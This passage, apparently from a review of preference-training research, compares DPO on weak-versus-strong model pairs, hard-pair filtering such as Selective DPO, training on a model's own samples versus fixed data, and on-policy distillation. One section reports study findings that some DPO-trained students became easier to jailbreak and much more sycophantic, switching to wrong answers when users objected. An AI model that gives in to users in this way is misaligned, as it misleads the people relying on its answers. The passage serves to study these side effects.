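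The small effect of the rejected response has a similar explanation. Geng and colleagues found that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters only up to a threshold, and most of the gaps in Pan and colleagues' datasets may have been above it. The two studies measured quality on different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most on AlpacaEval. Even there, training on Geng and colleagues' weak Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1, close to the 36.5 from Pan and colleagues' best tier. This comparison is also rough, because Geng and colleagues used six times as many pairs and the evaluation settings differed.

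The training losses differed as well. Geng and colleagues divided each response's Δ by its length in tokens and used a much larger β, trying 5 and 10 in their smaller experiments. With a β of 5, a change of one nat in the log-probability of a 300-token response moves the margin by 0.017, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary loss with β at 0.1. Training can therefore shift the policy about six times as far before the pair loses its weight. This may help a student learn from weak pairs, but neither study tested it.

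Both sets of results suggest that chosen responses should be about as good as the student's own, and rejected ones clearly worse. Stronger chosen responses can still help, especially when a model judges the outcome, but they don't make up for rejected responses that are nearly as good.

### Strong over weak in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* combines chosen responses from a strong model with a large gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. For the version of the model that reasons at length, its developers first tried more SFT on reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B. The paper reports that this "outright hurts" the model, and the developers concluded that it had little left to learn from imitation. When they used the same traces as chosen responses in DPO, with much worse responses as the rejected ones, the model improved on a wide range of benchmarks.

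The quality of the chosen responses can't explain this by itself, since SFT on the same traces did harm. If Pan and colleagues' theorem applies, pairing the traces with fresh samples from the student would have been close to SFT and might have done harm too. The bad responses from another model probably supplied the useful part of the signal.

For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B's response chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's rejected, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). When Blank, Ying and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen responses of this dataset, the 7B model's MMLU accuracy rose from 56.3% to 58.0%, compared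 with 57.5% after DPO. Part of the rise came from format, because the model had previously failed to give a recognizable answer to about 2% of the questions.

### Traits that come with the difference

A student that learns the difference between two models can also learn differences nobody intended to teach. When Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu models on safety, the models still refused about 96% of plainly harmful requests, but their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying) often fell. The student scored 90.1% on the three jailbreak tests before training. The table gives its average after training and the averages of the models that wrote the pairs.

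| Pairs | Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1% | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1% |

The pairs that did best on general benchmarks did worst here. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so preferring its responses favors the less resistant model. That can't be the full explanation, because the Llama pairs also weakened the student, even though their chosen responses came from the more resistant model. The researchers suggest that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, may be another cause.

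Blank and colleagues found a similar side effect in sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then objected to each answer in eleven ways, such as asking whether the model was sure, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Training | Switched to a wrong answer |
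|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 11.4% |
| Then DPO on the Tülu 3 data | 7.0% |
| Then DPO on Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 27.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| Then SFT on all chosen responses | 21.3% |
| Then DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| Then DPO on Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 38.1% |
| Then DPO on the same Qwen pairs, reversed | 0.6% |

Qwen3-32B switched only 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Both students became much more sycophantic than the model whose responses they had learned to prefer, just as the student in the headings experiment wrote far more headings than any of its examples contained. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on 15 different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Six other preference losses gave rates at least as high as DPO on the full Olmo 3 dataset.

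Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the chosen response give in to a false claim. Goodfire's method for tracing behaviour to particular pairs had worked for harmful compliance, but removing the 60,000 pairs it ranked highest for sycophancy barely changed the rate of sycophancy. In training runs on random subsets, the effect grew with the number of pairs and reached about the level of the official DPO model at 75,000. Filtering the data is therefore less promising than using teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or using a judge and many different writers.

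When the objection named a specific wrong answer, Tülu-3-8B-SFT switched 71.4% of the time before DPO and 59.7% of the time after training on the Qwen3 pairs, so the students had not simply learned to agree with users. A knowledge benchmark would not have revealed the problem, since this student's MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 57.6% to 58.5%.

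## Removing the pairs a model finds too hard

The Tülu experiments compared whole datasets, but pairs within a dataset also differ, and a student may be unable to learn from some of them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the hardest pairs in ordinary preference data do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. This is close to the claim that responses beyond a model's ability do harm, but whether it supports that claim depends on what makes a pair hard.

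### Two measures of difficulty

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty on pairs the model has not trained on. Their first measure, the learned step, is the training step after which the margin on a pair stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. At that margin, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. Their training runs use a β of 0.01, so to reach that margin, the log-probability of the chosen response must have risen by 40 nats relative to that of the rejected one.

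To test whether the order of learning depended on the run, the researchers tracked 300 pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten samples of training data for each. The models learned the pairs at steps ranging from 1 to 948, in much the same order every time. A mislabelled pair would also be learned late in every run, so a stable order doesn't show why a pair is hard.

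Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a full dataset. The second measure, validation loss, is the DPO loss on a pair under models trained on the half of the data that doesn't contain it. The two measures ranked the pairs very similarly in each of the four models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

Neither measure tests whether the student could write the chosen response. The loss on a held-out pair falls only if what the model learned from other pairs favours the chosen response, and rises if it favours the rejected one. A chosen response far above the student's ability can therefore belong to an easy pair if it resembles the other chosen responses. The students fitted Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs almost at once, so those pairs would presumably rank among the easiest, yet training on them did little to improve safety.

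### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turn the second measure into a method, Selective DPO. It splits the dataset into random halves three times and trains a copy of the student on each half with ordinary DPO, which gives six helper models. Each pair is absent from the training data of three helper models, and their average loss on the pair is its difficulty. The method then keeps the easiest pairs (half of them for UltraFeedback) and trains a fresh copy of the student on these from easy to hard. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) uses the same name for an unrelated method that selects tokens.

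The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and scores on GSM8K.

| Student | Training | Win rate | Length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SFT only | 6.2 | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT only | 4.6 | 6.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 48.8 |

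The gain over DPO is 9 to 16 points in the plain win rate and 7 to 12 points with length control. Part of the gain comes from longer answers, a tendency the researchers acknowledge. They also took the DPO win rates from another group's paper, so the training settings may differ. Their own runs are a fairer comparison. In those runs, across four models trained on UltraFeedback and judged by a reward model, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

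Selective DPO scored below DPO on GSM8K with all four models, and Mistral-7B lost half its score. Gao and colleagues say this is because many of the hard pairs involve mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Mistral-7B's score recovered to 28.6 when they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, so at least some of the removed pairs were evidently useful.

If difficulty is relative to capacity, larger models should tolerate harder pairs. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs from a curated dataset by the company Argilla, sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used, and it peaked at 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B.

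This result is the best evidence for the capacity explanation, because a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size. But in a single pass over sorted data, using a larger share also means more training, and the larger models may have kept benefiting from training for longer. They may also be less easily misled by a few wrong labels. The result resembles the capacity gap in distillation, except that here the difficulty comes from the pair rather than the teacher.

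### Label noise, forgetting and learning rate

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations on Mistral-7B with the Argilla data. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, in case those labels were wrong. They mixed random pairs into every batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy ones. They also raised and lowered the learning rate. Performance still dropped every time the model reached the hard pairs.

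Flipping every label is a crude test for noise, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave three quarters wrong. The researchers also ran the test on the cleaner of their two datasets, but the drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy. If most noisy pairs have a high validation loss, discarding half the data would remove many of them.

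A more selective correction on UltraFeedback is better evidence against noise as the main cause. When the researchers flipped only the labels that disagreed with a reward model, DPO's win rate rose by less than a point for both students in the table. This doesn't settle the question, because relabeling with a reward model misses some errors and introduces others.

### What the hardest pairs contain

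A pair can be hard because the chosen response is far above the student's level, because the two responses are nearly equal, or because the label is wrong. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues divided the pairs into three levels of difficulty and compared their lengths, reward-model scores and GPT-4 ratings. The scores of the chosen responses did not vary significantly with difficulty, though they should have risen if superior chosen responses made pairs hard. The hard pairs tended to be longer and to have more negative reward margins, meaning that the reward model preferred the rejected response. This trend was weak because the three levels overlapped heavily, but it suggests wrong labels more than excellent answers.

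Another appendix lists nine pairs from the Argilla data, ranked by their difficulty for Mistral-7B. In the three easiest, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one is baby talk full of giggles. The next three come from around the 60% mark, where performance starts to fall. Their labels are correct, but two of the tasks, adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 and translating a Japanese sentence into Filipino, need skills that a 7B model may lack.

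In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response punctuates it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Pacific coast. In another, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen one gushes about the World Cup in a childish voice without picking an option. Gao and colleagues consider both pairs mislabelled. The model had learned from the easy pairs to avoid baby talk, so the loss on the World Cup pair is high because its label contradicts the rest of the data.

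Wrong labels therefore seem to be the main problem among the very hardest pairs, while missing skill may matter more near the cut-off. The long addition is a plausible example of a response the model lacks the skill to produce. But three examples can't show how common such pairs are, and the researchers did not sample the models repeatedly to see whether they could ever produce the chosen responses. Their experiments are good evidence that some pairs in ordinary datasets do more harm than good, but only weak evidence that this happens because the chosen responses are out of reach.

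### Tests by other groups

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, retested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also proposed an alternative, MixDPO, which measures difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings. It applies DPO to pairs with a clear gap, then SFT to the chosen responses in the remaining pairs, which number about 7,400 in UltraFeedback. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the plain win rate.

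| Student and data | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 | 14.4 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 | 7.7 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.5 / 20.3 | 3.3 / 1.1 | 29.0 / 28.0 |

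Selective DPO's only large gain was in the plain win rate of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and it disappeared with length control. The result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is so close to zero that the run may have failed. These results are at best a partial replication.

In MixDPO, Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen responses of the narrow-gap pairs gave a better length-controlled win rate than discarding those pairs. This suggests that the chosen responses themselves were not harmful, since the student could use them once training no longer contrasted them with rejected responses of nearly equal quality. But moving about half the dataset to SFT cut the length-controlled win rate to 3.8.

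In another experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating. Its length-controlled win rate fell by a similar amount whether both responses were good (from 3.7 to 2.7) or poor (from 3.7 to 2.9). Removing the tenth or the half of UltraFeedback most prone to likelihood displacement, as measured by Razin and colleagues' CHES score, gave worse results than plain DPO, even though displacement is an obvious possible cause of the harm from equally rated pairs.

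*Learning More from Less* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' idea to models that read charts. It treats the pairs whose two charts look most alike as too hard and drops them.

### Rival selection rules

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the pairs with the highest and lowest influence. A pair's influence is how closely its gradient agrees with the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. In tests on two small models, training on the middle third of pairs worked best. Training on the lowest third made the models rank held-out pairs wrongly, and training on the highest third led to overfitting.

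Computing influence exactly took ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1B model, so the researchers approximate it with two scores that are faster to compute, including the DPO margin. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the middle 64% of UltraFeedback beat its SFT version on 84.0% of test prompts, compared with 77.6% when trained on the full data, 74.8% on a random 64%, and 64.3% on the discarded pairs.

Low influence tends to go with a small or negative margin, so this rule and Selective DPO should discard many of the same pairs. But Zhang and colleagues think those pairs are probably noisy or ambiguous, and don't attribute the problem to the student's capacity. *Less is More* (2025) also gives noise as the reason, and reports that training on a well-chosen 10% of the data matched or improved on training on all of it.

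Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping only the hardest pairs. They reason that a pair with a small margin has a larger weight in the DPO gradient, so the model learns more from it. They ranked the pairs with a separate, already trained Llama-3 model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the 10% with the smallest margins. On UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 18.4, the same as with the full data. A random 10% gave 17.5, and a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues gave 16.7.

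This is not a fair test of Selective DPO. Qi and colleagues describe the method differently and gave it only a tenth of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs also hurts. With 805 test questions, differences of one or two points may also be due to chance. Still, if the hardest pairs were mostly harmful, training only on them should have done much worse than training on a random sample.

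Separating pairs the student model can't yet rank from pairs it ranks firmly against the label reduces the conflict between the two recommendations. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by scoring each pair as the size of the reward model's margin minus the size of the student's. A pair scores high if the reward model's margin is large and the student's is close to zero. It scores low if the student strongly favours the response labelled worse, because the label may be wrong. In one such pair, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 and the student favoured the right one by 5.5.

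Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores gave two models length-controlled win rates 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than training on a random 40%. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the score that counted strong disagreement in a pair's favour, and GPT-4 agreed less often with the labels of the pairs that scored highest on that version.

Hard prompts can even be the most useful ones when the model learns from its own attempts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports this for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Prompts that the model often fails but sometimes solves keep producing a mixture of right and wrong answers. On easy prompts, the model soon succeeds every time, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from.

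## Fixed datasets against the model's own samples

A model that learns from its own attempts never has to copy text it could not have written. In iterative DPO, developers sample several responses to each prompt from the current model, score them, and run DPO with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. In online DPO, the model writes new pairs for every batch.

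When the chosen responses are the model's own samples, the model can produce their wording and has any skill behind them, since it has just used that skill. It may not have the knowledge, because it can get a fact such as a birth year right by luck. Rewarding the lucky answer teaches the model to guess.

Developers can reuse a fixed dataset for any student, but training on a model's own samples requires new ones for each model and each round. Generating eight 300-token responses to each of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts takes about 147 million tokens per round. The scorer is also the model's only source of information about which response is better, so if it gives longer answers higher scores, the model's answers can get longer every round.

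### The case for fresh samples

In 2024, three groups gave reasons to prefer a model's own samples. Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO to train 770-million-parameter models on four tasks, including summarization and helpful dialogue. Some runs used fixed pairs of responses, and others used pairs the model wrote during training. For the same drift from the starting model, training on fresh samples generally gave a higher win rate. In both sets of runs, the win rate eventually fell as training went on. The preference model that labelled the fresh samples also became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the preference model's training data.

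The researchers tested whether fresh samples help only because they are more varied. They saved all the samples from one run, shuffled them, and trained another copy of the starting model on them. On three of the four tasks, this worked little better than training on the original fixed data. The order therefore mattered, presumably because each sample had matched what the model was writing at the time. Mild shuffling did no harm, so a model probably doesn't need new samples at every step.

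In another test, the final policy from a successful run wrote both responses in every pair. The starting model improved only slightly when trained on these pairs, although the responses were far better than its own. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because the final policy was the same network after more training. Both responses were above the starting model's level, as in the two Tülu runs where a 72B model's answers did harm. Tang and colleagues got better results when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses.

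Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when training benefits from fresh samples from the model. Fresh samples helped when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made little difference when the reward favoured responses of average length. The researchers therefore recommend using a model's own samples when the starting model rarely produces the best responses.

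*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for training on the model's own samples. Suppose a dataset compares only responses A and B, and the ideal policy gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. A policy that gives them 54% and 36%, and the remaining 10% to a response C, has the same ratio of A to B and therefore the same DPO loss, even if C is nonsense. A method that samples from the policy would eventually produce C and could penalize it.

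More formally, coverage means that the ratio of policy to reference probability stays below a constant for every response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly unless this bound holds for all policies. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends the argument to repeated rounds of on-policy training. In a simplified model, each round makes the next batch more informative, so training converges faster than it does on fixed data.

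Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies DPO to fixed pairs and uses the model's own unlabelled samples only to measure and penalize drift. On a summarization task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its drift was 49 nats rather than 69. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. So some of the benefit of using a model's own samples doesn't require scoring them.

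### Models that gained more from fixed data

Later results varied more. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Zetian Sun, Dongfang Li and colleagues trained several models for two rounds, using either fixed data or the model's own samples in each round. The fixed data were pairs of UltraFeedback responses written by various models. To produce its own samples, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

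| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 3.1 points from fixed data and 9.5 from its own samples. Zephyr gained 12.7 from fixed data and 5.6 from its own samples, while Phi-2 gained 0.2 from fixed data and lost 1.6 with its own samples. Llama-3 had already been through preference training, but this version of Zephyr had only been through SFT. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had no instruction training until the researchers gave it a round of SFT.

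Zephyr scored highest when it was trained on fixed data first and its own samples second. The reverse order left it 11 points lower. Its answers more than doubled in average length during the fixed-data round, so part of what it learned there was to write more. A model that writes short answers has few long ones to sample, so it can learn this only gradually from its own pairs. Length control should remove most of the direct effect of length on the score, but longer answers can also contain more useful content.

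### Two stages and a test

Sun, Li and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely produces responses that match them, so it needs varied responses from outside. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses, and data quality matters more.

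The test for which stage a model is in uses 2,000 prompts, each with two responses from the model and two from the fixed dataset. PairRM compares each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model is in the second stage and should train on its own samples. The test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

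Before training, Llama-3's own responses won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two counts, but its procedure and results fit this reading.) After a round of training on fixed data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own samples then became the better source of training data.

The researchers added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B and tested each of the five models at three points: before training, after a round on fixed data, and after a round on its own samples. The test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases, but in four of those the two results were less than a point apart. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on fixed data then improved it by 8.5 points, and training on its own samples by 5.5. The researchers attribute this to the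 lower quality of Zephyr's samples, which won 46% of the time under a different, length-controlled comparison. If so, PairRM's comparisons were misleading in this case.

They also repeated the experiment on three of the models with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. The results mostly agreed with the test, but Llama-3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on its own samples after a round on fixed data, even though the test had predicted that its own samples would work better.

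The test measures only which source the judge prefers, so its success supports training on whichever source has the better responses, without any need for stages. The evidence for a separate need for variety comes from another experiment, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses in each pair used to train Zephyr. In the length-controlled comparison, these responses beat the chosen responses in the fixed dataset 58.8% of the time.

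| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain from the start | Gain after a round on fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, various models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Two responses by Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Two responses by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Quality alone can't explain the first column, because Llama-3's better responses helped less than half as much as the fixed dataset. But variety was measured by how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses differed during training, and pairs from two different models usually also differ more in quality than two samples from one model. Zephyr may therefore have needed a clearer difference between good and bad responses, as Geng and colleagues' results would suggest, rather than more variety.

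From the start, Zephyr gained about as much from training on Llama-3's responses as on its own, so unfamiliar wording seems to have done little harm. In the second round, training on its own samples gave a length-controlled win rate 4 points higher, but the plain win rates were nearly equal (36.9% and 37.0%).

These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when good responses were rare. Much of the conflict comes from what each group compared. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests of freshness, the older data also came from the model being trained, so they offered no better responses from outside. The reward depended on length, so the model nearly always had a slightly shorter response to learn from and could improve in small steps over many batches. Phi-2 had two samples per prompt and at most two rounds, and a small judge chose between answers that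 may both have been poor.

### Limits of a model's own samples

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, because the model's own output limits what it can learn from. If 1% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, the chance of getting at least one good response (pass@k) is about 8% with 8 independent samples and 47% with 64. Reaching 95% takes about 300 samples.

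The scorer also has to rank the good response first. Suppose it ranks 2% of bad responses above the good one. A single good response then comes first 87% of the time among 8 samples, but only 28% of the time among 64. The scorer's reliability therefore limits how much drawing more samples helps.

Training on a set of weak responses still works if one is clearly better than another. But if all eight answers to a maths problem are wrong in the same way, the scorer may only be able to rank them by style.

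Pairs from one model can also be too similar. Zhao and Li, who proposed giving the model hints, argue that two samples from the same model often share errors and differ little in log-probability, which weakens the training signal. The small difference in log-probability doesn't matter at the start of DPO, when all pairs have equal weight. But judges are more likely to mislabel responses of nearly equal quality, and similar pairs are prone to likelihood displacement.

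Repeated rounds of training on its own responses may reinforce a model's flaws. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, trained a 66-billion-parameter model this way for three rounds, with Qwen2-72B as the judge. Its score on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, started at 6.08 and was 6.22, 6.12 and 6.21 after the three rounds. The paper's own method reached 6.43, 6.74 and 6.96. In half of that method's data, the chosen responses came from people and a 175-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from smaller or older models.

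Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's own samples carry over its flaws. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because their method also changed the loss and gave the model access to better answers. Training on a model's own samples doesn't always stall this early. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 10.5 points in its second round, and the attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' safety experiment kept falling for three rounds.

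In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the human and 175B answers as the chosen responses and varied who wrote the rejected ones. The student's score on an in-house benchmark rose from 3.87 to between 4.05 and 4.12 when another model wrote the rejected responses, but only to 3.90 when the student wrote them. The student's own text was again a poor choice for the rejected responses when the labels depended only on who wrote each response.

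Another risk is that the model's responses become more alike. *DIVE* (2025) warns that preference training reduces variety and that this reduction accumulates over rounds. It proposes drawing more samples per question and keeping responses from all earlier rounds. Training on a teacher's text can also reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a model lost 62% of its variety on average after SFT on reasoning text from two teachers. A version trained to answer without long reasoning lost 38% during SFT and had its sharpest drop during DPO.

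### Mixing the two sources

If outside responses add variety and a model's own samples fit what it currently does, using both may work better than using either alone. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested a half-and-half mixture of the two on two students and two prompt sets. Every run used the same number of pairs, and a 27B reward model scored the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

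| Pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Fixed | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture was best in all four settings, by 1.5 to almost 6 points, while the two sources did about equally well on their own. In the two-round experiment, by contrast, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did much better with its own samples. The models and judges differed between the experiments, so a result for one model may not hold even for closely related models.

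The averages also combine tasks with opposite results. Llama-3.1 scored 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 higher on coding prompts after training on its own samples than after training on fixed data. Fixed data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that outside responses are more useful where many different answers are acceptable. Each category covers only a small part of AlpacaEval, so the differences on the open-ended tasks could be due to chance.

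A pair can also contain one response from each source. *AIR* (2025) collected four responses by Tülu-3-8B-SFT and four by other models for each prompt. Training on pairs that combined a Tülu response with an outside one scored 1.38 points higher than training on pairs of outside responses, and 2.56 points higher than training on pairs of Tülu responses. Score differences within pairs had the same distribution in all versions, so a wider quality gap doesn't explain the advantage. Pan and colleagues had also improved Tülu by adding its own samples for a tenth of the prompts.

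Outside data are not always worth adding, however. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on responses from the smaller aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM-9B's own samples had improved it in most settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the responses, not to their quality, but a test with only one outside model, and a smaller one, can't separate the two explanations.

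Recent lab reports describe different practices. Ai2 built Olmo 3's preference pairs mainly from other models' responses. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used the model's own samples for safety training and had a larger model judge them. According to Sun, Li and colleagues, Qwen3's developers used outside responses first and then the model's own, the order that worked best for Zephyr, but they did not use preference pairs.

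## A teacher that scores the student's own text

A stronger model can also teach without supplying any text. In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big],$$

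where π_T is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's text. SFT on a teacher's answers minimizes the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's text. In practice, developers often use reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio log π_T − log π_θ as the reward for each token.

Suppose a student answers the question "What is 12 × 12?" with three tokens:

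| Token | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |
| exactly | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| 124 | 50% | 1% | −3.91 |

Training sharply lowers the probability of "124" and hardly changes that of "exactly". Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole answer would have penalized all three tokens. The first token also becomes less likely, but only because the teacher would have worded the answer differently, so the student still picks up some of the teacher's style. Training directly raises the probability of the right answer, 144, only when the student happens to write it. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, but Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that scoring just the token the student wrote worked about as well.

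*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two papers from 2024. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues used it to train language models with reverse KL divergence, and Agarwal and colleagues extended it to other divergences and to mixtures of student-written and fixed text. Large laboratories now use it. Li, Zuo and colleagues cite Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi.

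### Answers the student can already reach

Because the student writes all the text, it never has to copy wording it would not produce. But this also limits what a strong teacher can add. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, compare how the reverse divergence D_R and the forward divergence D_F change with the student's logit z_v for a token v:

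$$\frac{\partial D_R}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v)\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D_R\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial D_F}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \pi_T(v).$$

Suppose the teacher gives a token 90% and the student gives it 0.1%, and both put the rest of their probability on one other token. The gradient for the first token is −0.90 with forward KL and −0.009 with reverse KL, so reverse KL pushes the student towards that token about a hundred times more weakly. The method therefore mostly strengthens what the student already does some of the time.

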